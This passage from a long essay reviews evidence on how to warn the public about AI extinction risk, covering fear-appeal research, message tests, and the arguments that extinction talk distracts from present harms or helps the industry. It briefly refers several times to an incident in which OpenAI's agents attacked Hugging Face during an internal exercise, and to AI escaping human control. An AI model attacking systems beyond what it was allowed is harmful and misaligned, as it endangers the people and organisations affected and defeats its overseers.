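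Most of the relevant evidence comes from health campaigns. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 127 papers on fear appeals. Darebin Climate Action Now quotes their conclusion that fear appeals change attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and that there are "no identified circumstances under which they backfire". The average effect was modest, but the result counts against Hodder and Martin's claim that fear could be counterproductive, and against the part of Witte's model that predicts a backlash when people feel helpless.

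Other specialists disagree with Tannenbaum. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute with no clear result. The psychologist Gerjo Kok and his colleagues hold that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them. Hodder and Martin relied on the review of health campaigns that Kok co-wrote, so they were presenting one side of this dispute.

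Researchers have less evidence about what frightening messages make people do than about how they make people feel. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, pooled 13 road safety experiments with 3,044 participants and found that threatening messages had a large effect on fear. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated. That study compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many people had the injection.

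The largest test on climate change suggests a similar gap. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared short interventions, including one that gave people frightening information about the climate, in 63 countries. According to *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, a related analysis of 51,224 people in 60 countries, participants received one of 11 interventions or read an unrelated literary passage. They then rated statements such as "Climate change is a global emergency", gave their views on nine policies, and could choose to do a tedious number-checking task that led to real trees being planted. The frightening information made people more willing to share a message on social media, which takes almost no effort. None of the interventions got people to do more of the number-checking task,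 and the frightening one led them to do less.

A more recent American study tested 17 approaches to encouraging collective action, such as joining a campaign, on 31,324 people. Positive messages were the ones that worked, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026).

It is unclear how far the health research applies to AI, because smokers benefit personally from quitting, whereas nobody can lower the risk of losing control of AI by giving up chatbots. Action on AI depends on whether people think they can achieve something together, and climate experiments have produced conflicting results on how threatening messages affect that belief. Feldman and Hart found that stories about harm reduced people's confidence in acting. In a 2015 study cited by the Melbourne handbook, people who read a high-threat message had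 more confidence in collective action than people who read one that played the threat down. The results may differ because the experiments made different comparisons. A story about floods may be discouraging compared with a story about solutions, but still more motivating than one that says there is little to worry about.

If Witte's model is even partly right, a speaker who calls AI an emergency should also tell people what they can do about it, such as which bill to ask their representative to support. A demand like "Congress must ban superintelligence" is addressed to legislators and gives most listeners nothing to do. Local votes on data centres give people something they can achieve, which may be part of their appeal, though blocking one data centre does little to reduce the risk of extinction.

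### Which objections apply to AI

*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner who had begun reading about AI, warns about deadlines using the example of the 1.5°C target. The target focused attention and gave advocates something to hold governments to. But many people came to imagine it as a cliff edge, although the science pointed to many separate thresholds, some of which would unfold over a decade and others over thousands of years. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost and that "every fraction of a degree matters". The essay describes the same habit in arguments about when artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, will arrive.

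A campaign loses credibility when its deadline passes, though neither the 1.5°C target nor Caldicott's six months shows how much. Sceptics may treat a deadline for action as a prediction of disaster. The March 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause without claiming that catastrophe would otherwise follow, but an opponent can still point out that six months went by and nothing terrible happened. Campaigners are safer giving a range and saying that preparation must start early because treaties take years. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by refusing to give a date.

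Hodder and Martin wanted a movement that would still be strong ten years later. Whether that concern applies to AI depends on how soon the danger comes. If dangerous AI is five years away, a short burst of pressure might be enough, and exhausting campaigners would matter less. If it is 30 years away, AI campaigners could repeat the history of the peace movement. Nobody knows which is right, so relying entirely on a short burst is risky.

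Their objection to depending on governments is weaker for AI. Climate change has billions of emitters, while only a handful of laboratories lead AI development, so ordinary people can do much less directly about AI and a law could do much more. But their reason for distrusting governments still holds. A government that wants its country to win the AI race is about as unreliable an ally as one that owns coal mines, so campaigners will probably need public pressure to move it.

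The objection about large technical fixes is stronger for AI than for climate change. Officials who believe that superintelligence is close and will decide which country dominates may conclude that they should build it first. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. Climate campaigners invoked the Manhattan Project to speed up work on a solution, but invoking it for AI could speed up development of the dangerous technology itself. A speaker can reduce this risk by saying plainly that the emergency calls for a halt, but cannot control how a rival politician will use the word "emergency".

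Hodder and Martin's point about ranking causes is tactical and does not show that the ranking is wrong. If Hinton's estimate is about right, extinction from AI is more important than most other issues. Campaigners may still lose allies by saying so, which could be one reason Sanders put jobs, privacy and children in the same speech.

*Notes from the other existential risk* says that many climate campaigners treated adaptation, such as preparing for floods and heat, as surrender. Al Gore called belief in adaptation "a kind of laziness" in 1992 but had changed his mind by 2008. The essay suggests that people who work on AI safety may neglect adaptation in a similar way. Someone who thinks any loss of control would be final has little reason to plan for a limited one. But the Hugging Face attack was limited, and hospitals and banks can prepare for the next one.

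Disasters rarely persuade people in the way some campaigners privately hope, according to the essay. Neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor the 2022 floods in Pakistan led to change anywhere near the scale of the problem. The essay's explanation comes from the social philosopher Roman Krznaric, who argues that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old ones, all at the same time. After the Hugging Face attack, the essay observes, people were shocked, others replied that it was only a test with the guardrails deliberately off, and the news moved on. The essay argues that AI policy has plenty of ideas but lacks a broad movement. The attack may have had more effect than the essay suggests, since Sanders and Casar introduced their bill two months later, but the bill did not get out of committee.

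The essay blames fear for much of the denial and helplessness that climate campaigners met, and credits school strikes with helping to build the movement that had been missing. But the school strikers also used fear. Greta Thunberg, who started the strikes, told the World Economic Forum in January 2019 that "our house is on fire" and that she wanted the leaders there to panic. Millions of people joined the strikes later that year, ten years after Hodder and Martin had wondered whether the climate movement would last. The strikes also gave frightened teenagers something to do together every Friday.

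## The case for leading with jobs, children and other everyday harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that fear moves people to act, but think extinction is the wrong fear to start with. They want rules that reduce catastrophic risk, and they think campaigners are more likely to get them by talking about lost jobs and harm to children.

Their argument starts from the low priority the public gives AI. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public ranks an issue low, lobbyists and officials decide the outcome, and they expected this to favour the industry in Washington.

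Around 60 percent of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI, about the same as the shares in Seismic's survey who were concerned about its effect on jobs (57 percent) or relationships (60 percent). But Trippenbach and colleagues question whether concern about extinction can turn into political pressure. In their view, three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass movement, which they attribute to three features of human psychology.

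### Three barriers to the extinction message

One barrier is that people avoid thinking about their own death. Terror management theory holds that a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people who hear "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will notice the message and then dismiss it. They suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it".

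Many studies support the theory, but psychologists dispute how reliable their findings are. In a classic experiment, people who had just written about their own death judged a critic of their country more harshly than people who had written about something else. Many Labs 4, a replication project with 21 laboratories, did not find this effect, though supporters of the theory contest the analysis. The research on fear appeals and the marches against nuclear weapons also count against the idea that people cannot engage with mortal danger. Trippenbach and colleagues respond to the nuclear example by pointing out that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. That is reasonable, but it implies that the main obstacle is a lack of experience rather than the thought of death.

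There is a little direct evidence about AI. In a pilot study that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, people read a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 percent were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent were more supportive of federal regulation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that concern also rose among people who attended a talk on extinction at Harvard, but they had chosen to come. Neither result is strong evidence about the general public, though both show that some people can hear the message without shutting it out.

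The barrier with the best evidence is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months is 64 times as large after three years, but someone who expects it to keep growing by the same amount as in the first six months will guess only seven times. In experiments that Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give estimates below a tenth of the correct figure. Trippenbach and colleagues think this makes scenarios of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic. But people need to understand exponential growth only to see why the danger might come soon, and they can sense that change is fast without calculating its rate. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), 57 percent of Americans said the world was moving too fast for them to keep up.

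The remaining barrier is that nothing in most people's lives resembles an AI takeover. People remember a word better if they have asked themselves whether it describes them, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. The finding is solid, but it concerns memory, and Trippenbach and colleagues extend it to political engagement.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence for that extension comes from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even around major events such as the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. One possible reason is that parents can imagine losing a child. Still, someone who worries about losing control of AI might never search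 for "AI extinction", and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data is volatile. The public may also have heard less about extinction than they assume. Wilson thinks the subject had mostly dropped out of major media, which could explain the low interest.

Polls suggest that people can worry about AI without having a personal stake. Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology studies, found people more concerned about AI's effect on society than on their own lives. Jobs may follow the same pattern. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll at about the same time, only 41 percent of employed Americans said they worried about losing their own job or hours to AI, though the questions differ too much for an exact comparison. Personal experience of AI is also growing.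 In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, 58 percent of voters said AI had made their lives noticeably different.

Everyday harms do not automatically lead people to act, either. In an exploratory study, *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) discussed threats to jobs and privacy in interviews with 13 people. Many felt powerless and saw the rise of AI as inevitable. Trippenbach and colleagues admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of their three barriers applies to AI.

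### The message test

They did test which messages people preferred, to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States, recruited online through five panel providers. They set demographic quotas and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

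They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, and compared them using maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. On average, each person saw each message about three times. A score of zero means that people picked a message as best about as often as worst.

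| Theme | Overall result | Groups that responded relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, with the least variation between messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often picked as worst | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as worst | People aged 35 to 44 |
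| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth |

Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. The abstract and an online summary, the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, call it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which overstates the result because the youngest group was an exception. The written results rank the themes but don't give the size of the gaps between them. A gap in MaxDiff scores cannot show how many more people would sign a petition, because the method only compares messages with each other. Respondents had to pick a best and a worst message even if they found all 18 moving or all 18 dull.

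The order of the themes does not fit the three barriers very well. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, and few Americans have any experience of them, yet messages about them did better than messages about mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that security fears at the time raised the weapons score. They also trace much of the poor result for mental health to a single message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme averages zero. One awkward sentence can shift a theme's average that much, so three messages are also a small sample for judging existential risk, though the researchers found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

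People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Children may therefore be the better subject for a campaign, even though jobs scored higher.

Another message test gave a different result for inequality. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the two statements with the highest net agreement among US voters was that AI works against "the working man" and serves to install a rich and powerful elite. That survey measured whether people agreed with a statement, not whether it would make them act. Trippenbach and colleagues did not observe action either, since nobody in their test had to sign or send anything.

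Everyone involved works in campaigning or policy. The Seismic Foundation's press release *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) describes Seismic as a non-profit "dedicated to making responsible AI a human priority". Bhambra works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have a professional interest in public campaigns, but no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. They believe the risk is real and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

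### The two groups they would approach first

Trippenbach and colleagues also name two groups as especially receptive. They identified these groups from the five-country survey, which asked people to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposed statements. They used principal component analysis to combine answers that tended to go together into a smaller number of scales. They then used a mixture model to estimate how likely each person was to belong to each of 20 groups, and assigned each person to the most likely one. Five of the groups combined a readiness to take civic action with either concern about AI or a job exposed to it.

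They chose two of these five. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are well educated, use AI often and protest more than most. They are twice as likely as the average person to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. The "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, are more affluent, slightly older and socially progressive. They vote and sign petitions. They also tend to distrust AI developers, and 60 percent think there is too little regulation of AI.

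It makes sense for a campaign to start with people who already sign petitions. But Trippenbach and colleagues selected the groups partly for their civic habits and report no results from testing messages on either one, so we can't conclude that messages about everyday harms work especially well on them. The World Guardians also feel that their own jobs are fairly safe, and 57 percent of them worry about AI making decisions in warfare. They seem to act on large public dangers even when they have no personal stake.

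### After the Hugging Face attack

The message test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the US research firm Engagious, suggests that the attack changed what a warning could achieve. Engagious ran one round of tests in late July 2026 and another in August. Conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial up or down to show how they felt about a script as they heard it.

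In July the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced these citations with a plain account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

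Engagious recommends starting with jobs, data centres, children and privacy, then describing the Hugging Face incident, then catastrophe, and ending with specific rules. This approach still includes extinction. Describing the incident also weakens the third barrier, because an event that has already happened at a real company can make the danger seem plausible even to people it did not affect.

But the evidence is thin. Engagious does not say how many people participated or who paid for the work. It did not test the reverse order, so we can't tell whether starting with jobs helped. Other parts of the script also changed. The August version included an admission that the risk sounded like something from Hollywood, and participants responded by naming films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious thinks the films gave them a familiar reference point, whereas ControlAI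 fears that robot imagery has the opposite effect.

### Making a distant risk feel close

If the problem is that people cannot connect a danger to their own lives, a campaigner could try to help them make the connection instead of changing the subject. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system to do this. A participant first answers questions about their life. The system then writes the opening of a story in which a policy problem affects them, and the participant continues it for six or seven minutes. When they pause, the system suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

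The two experiments were about science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, not AI risk. In the first, participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to the grants that train specialists. In the second, the cyberattack disrupted everyday services such as card payments. Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned people to the system or to one of two comparison groups, which either read a ready-made story on the same topic or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

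The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary.

| Topic | Compared with | Issue felt closer | More support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding (1,007 people) | Ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite cybersecurity (894 people) | Ready-made story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

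The system made both issues feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it changed people's views on satellite policy much more than their views on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. Other differences between the experiments could also explain it. The researchers measured opinions right after the writing task, so the effects may have faded later.

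The satellite result is encouraging for anyone who wants to warn about AI misuse, since an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would disrupt daily life in much the same way. Extinction is harder to fit into such a story because it would leave no daily life to describe. Some participants already found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own troubles that they lost sight of the policy, and stories about losing a job to AI could have the same effect. AI has also had so much news coverage that opinions about it may be as hard to change as opinions on science funding.

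### From everyday worries to rules on dangerous models

Trippenbach and colleagues want everyday concerns about AI to reduce catastrophic risk. In their account, people who worry about jobs or children come to treat AI as a higher priority. Politicians then face demands from many directions at once and pass rules that also cover the most dangerous systems. The analogy is to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda, though Trippenbach and colleagues do not predict that AI will follow the same course.

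Some evidence supports the early steps. In a June report by Futurion (2026) and Seismic, Swedes named war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as the biggest problems in society and expected AI to make both worse. AI could therefore come to matter more to people through issues they already rank highly. The local votes against data centres show that concern about something nearby can lead to action.

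The last step in the argument is the weakest. A law requiring chatbots to check users' ages applies to products on sale. It does not affect how a company trains its next model or what that model does inside the company before release, and the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal exercise. Worry about jobs leads even more naturally to remedies other than safety rules. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* describes a Blue Rose poll in which nearly 60 percent of people chose government help for workers who lose their jobs to AI over incentives for American technology companies. The poll question did not offer safety rules as an option, so it does not show that people prefer aid to such rules. But a government could pay for retraining without slowing any dangerous project.

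Trippenbach and colleagues recognise the danger of "shallow interventions" and name broader measures that a scandal over chatbots and children could lead to, including safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Whether these help against catastrophe depends on the details. Testing how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager doesn't show whether the model can help design a pathogen. But a regulator with expert staff and a legal right to inspect models could add a test for that later, and whistleblower protection would help employees worried about either kind of harm.

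In the first round of the Engagious research, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Engagious recommends measures including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation". If larger studies confirm these findings, campaigners could ask for those measures directly instead of hoping that a law on chatbots will lead to them.

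### The honesty objection

The moral objection to leading with everyday harms is that speakers who mainly fear extinction are hiding their real reason for campaigning. Listeners might reasonably feel used if they learned that a campaign about children's safety was meant mostly to build support for something else. Trippenbach and colleagues have published their reasoning, but few people who see a campaign advert will read it, and opponents can quote it.

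The damage could also go beyond any single campaign. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats society's failure to discuss extinction risk properly as a danger in itself. It recommends checking whether researchers feel able to state their views honestly and whether public and expert opinion agree. If every researcher worried about extinction led with jobs, each might be acting sensibly, but the public would never learn how worried they were.

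Campaigners can reply that the everyday harms are real and deserve attention for their own sake. A parent who supports safety tests because chatbots have harmed children gets safer chatbots, whatever else the campaigner hopes the tests will achieve. This is a good answer when the proposed rule would reduce the harm the campaign describes. It would not excuse presenting a limit on the size of training runs as a child protection measure.

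Stories about everyday harms can also mislead people. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", because people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. A campaign that relies on this may lead parents to overestimate the risk to their own child. The evidence on work is also mixed. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a German study that found no sizeable effect of AI on workers' well-being or mental health between 2000 and 2020, before chatbots became common.

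Mentioning both kinds of harm, as Sanders and the Engagious script do, answers most of the objection, but a 30-second advert may have time for only one.

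## The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms or serve the industry

Trippenbach and colleagues believe the danger of extinction is real but think it is the wrong subject to open with. Other critics want far less talk of extinction. Some say it draws attention away from harms that AI is causing now, some say it helps AI companies, and others call it a panic that will lead to bad laws.

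Critics often make these claims together. After the extinction statement of May 2023, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. He also said that such talk distracted the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". The first remark concerns the signatories' motives and the second concerns the effect on the public and regulators, so either could be true without the other. Critics who complain of distraction or industry influence mostly want stricter rules for AI companies and think extinction talk hinders them, while those who complain of panic expect the same talk to produce rules that are too strict.

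### The distraction argument

In March 2023, DAIR had objected that the open letter calling for a six-month pause addressed none of the harms already under way (DAIR, 2023). It said companies were exploiting workers and taking data to build their products, synthetic media was spreading, and power was concentrating in a few hands. DAIR wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. It also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

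DAIR's best point is that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." People debating what a "powerful digital mind" might decide to do may forget to ask who is building it and on what terms. Hou and colleagues' experiment gives little support to this concern, since human-like descriptions of AI did not change how much responsibility readers assigned to developers, at least for minor mishaps.

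The rest of the argument is about scarce attention, since a legislature has limited days for hearings and a newspaper has one front page. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. It appeals to the risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Popular Science reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the organisation behind the extinction statement, thinks it would be reckless either to prioritise only present harms or to ignore them.

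These replies show that a person can care about both extinction and present harms without contradiction, which DAIR doesn't have to deny. The distraction claim depends on whether hearing more about extinction makes people care less about present harms, and an experiment can test that.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, conducted between February and June 2024 with different participants in each. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

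In each experiment, one group read five headlines and the opening lines of their stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" meant how likely they thought AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" meant the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. If extinction talk distracts people, those who read the existential headlines should have given immediate harms lower ratings. The table shows how those headlines changed the ratings, in points on the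 scale. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after a correction for testing 69 hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
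| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Five of the six results for immediate harms point upwards if anything, and the exception is the impact rating in Study 2. That drop narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). It would have been slight evidence of distraction, but it did not recur in Study 3, where the P value suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. The studies differed in that half of the people in Study 2 were British, and everyone in it rated only one statement of each kind, whereas people in Study 3 rated them all. The article's title is therefore a little firmer than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe more carefully as no consistent evidence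 of distraction.

The study did not test why concern about present harms held up, but its data suggest two possible reasons. Answers about existential and immediate risks formed two separate clusters, so people seem to treat them as different subjects. Participants also thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw, and five headlines may not be enough to change that belief.

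The results may also depend on the question format, because someone who rates two dangers separately can raise one score without lowering the other, while a newspaper editor has to choose one lead story. The first two studies also included rankings, which do force a choice, but the main text gives effect sizes only for the ratings. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further than Hoes and Gilardi, arguing that worries about AI usually reinforce each other. Study 1 fits that idea, since the existential headlines also raised the capability rating for immediate harms, but in Study 3 the increase was smaller and no longer significant.

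In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. Participants in the study read for a few minutes and answered immediately. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the result counts against the idea that warnings simply distract individuals, but leaves open how they affect political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. DAIR was mostly worried about those effects.

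### Newspapers, funders and governments

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* provides some evidence on newspapers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles published online in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an AI model to pick out the 12,385 that described negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven categories. An article could count in more than one category. These were the five largest categories in the American articles.

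| Type of risk | Share of US articles |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 37.3% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% |

The safety category includes stories about AI escaping human control as well as more ordinary failures, such as a chatbot whose guardrails break easily. Extinction through loss of control therefore made up less than a fifth of the coverage, far less than jobs, inequality and the environment. Within the safety category, right-leaning outlets were more likely to write about extinction, while left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable products.

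But this is an average over nearly three years, so it cannot show whether extinction stories displaced other stories, and it could hide a few weeks in spring 2023 when extinction dominated. Allaham and colleagues could also retrieve only about a sixth of the articles they had identified, because many were behind paywalls or no longer online. A test of displacement would follow coverage week by week and account for the overall growth in AI news.

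The record on policy and funding mostly counts against the distraction argument. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR itself a further $1.1 million in August 2023. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. The organisers said that other international processes were better placed to handle present harms, which is reasonable if those processes get comparable attention from heads of government.

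*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms did not fall and in some cases grew. This answers the claim that present harms are being ignored, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that they get less attention than they would without extinction warnings, since interest in all AI topics grew after ChatGPT. A better test would be to count parliamentary hearings and bills by type of harm before and after spring 2023.

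### Whether the companies benefit

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that extinction warnings serve the industry. In December 1953, cigarette company executives met in New York and decided to respond to evidence that smoking was harmful by continually asking for more research. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by talking about an enormous future danger, which makes present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the makers of AI know how to control it.

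Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. In a September 2023 speech, she repeated the extinction statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had accepted in the United States. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril notes that a 2021 Commission document had not listed the collapse of society among AI's risks.

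One way a company could gain from extinction warnings is advertising, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how AI firms centre their pitch to investors on claims that artificial general intelligence is months or weeks away. But a company can promise investors a very capable system without saying that it might kill people. Extinction warnings also look like a poor way to advertise to the general public. The clearest effect of Hou and colleagues' Doomsday packet was to lower people's belief that AI is good for society.

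Extinction warnings could also serve the industry by steering regulation. A company might prefer rules about hypothetical future systems to rules about the chatbot it sells today, or might want a licence requirement that small competitors cannot afford to meet. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Critics saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out, although someone who sincerely feared those models could ask for the same thing.

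Documents in which executives discuss using extinction warnings to avoid rules or raise money would be evidence of motive. Lawsuits against tobacco companies uncovered similar documents. Kayser-Bril has none, and he thinks executives more likely noticed that the story worked and went along with it than planned it in a secret meeting. His other evidence for a motive is that no executive who signed the March 2023 letter then paused AI development. That does look bad, especially for Elon Musk, who started a new AI company that year. But people who feared the technology would also be expected to continue if they feared losing to a rival more. Musk was already calling AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, the year before he helped found OpenAI, so he did not invent the worry to sell an AI product.

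Evidence that extinction warnings had these effects might show that legislators who heard them dropped planned rules on bias, or that the warnings brought in investment. The AI Act became law in 2024, after von der Leyen's speech, and it includes duties for companies that supply AI for hiring and credit decisions. Attempts to weaken the Act came later, but that order of events doesn't show that her speech caused them. Pressure from industry and fear of falling behind the United States and China could explain them.

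The companies' lobbying is partly at odds with the accusation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft. It would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. A company that wanted attention on future risks should have supported it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic gave it qualified support after securing changes, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. The lobbying is still consistent with a narrower accusation, that companies like to talk about extinction as long as nothing binding comes of it. OpenAI, for example, signed a one-sentence statement and fought the bill. That charge of inconsistency is fair, but it is a reason to ask for binding rules rather than to stop warning people.

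Some people in the industry have also criticized extinction warnings. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay dismissing the danger, and Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, warned that speculation about the future could crowd out more immediate challenges. Clegg was speaking for one of the largest AI companies, so if a claim is suspect whenever it suits a company, that applies to the distraction argument as well as to extinction warnings.

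Many of the people who give the warnings have little to gain. Hinton left Google to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, was prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth to remain free to criticise the company. Bengio has spent his career mainly at a university, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the companies' most important work. Such people can be wrong, and they can have other interests, such as donations or reputation. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter. But a plan by AI companies to sell more chatbots does not explain why people outside those companies want them shut down. Even the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who accused the signatories of bluffing, told Popular Science that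 most of them "mean well".

### Company power in the research on existential risk

A person can be sincere and still describe the danger in a way that suits the companies, for instance by leaving them out of it. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for such descriptions in academic research. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic publications, Scopus and Web of Science, for articles that linked AI to existential or catastrophic risk, human extinction or loss of control. They kept 81 of the 233 results after removing duplicates and articles that dealt with the subject only in passing. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81.

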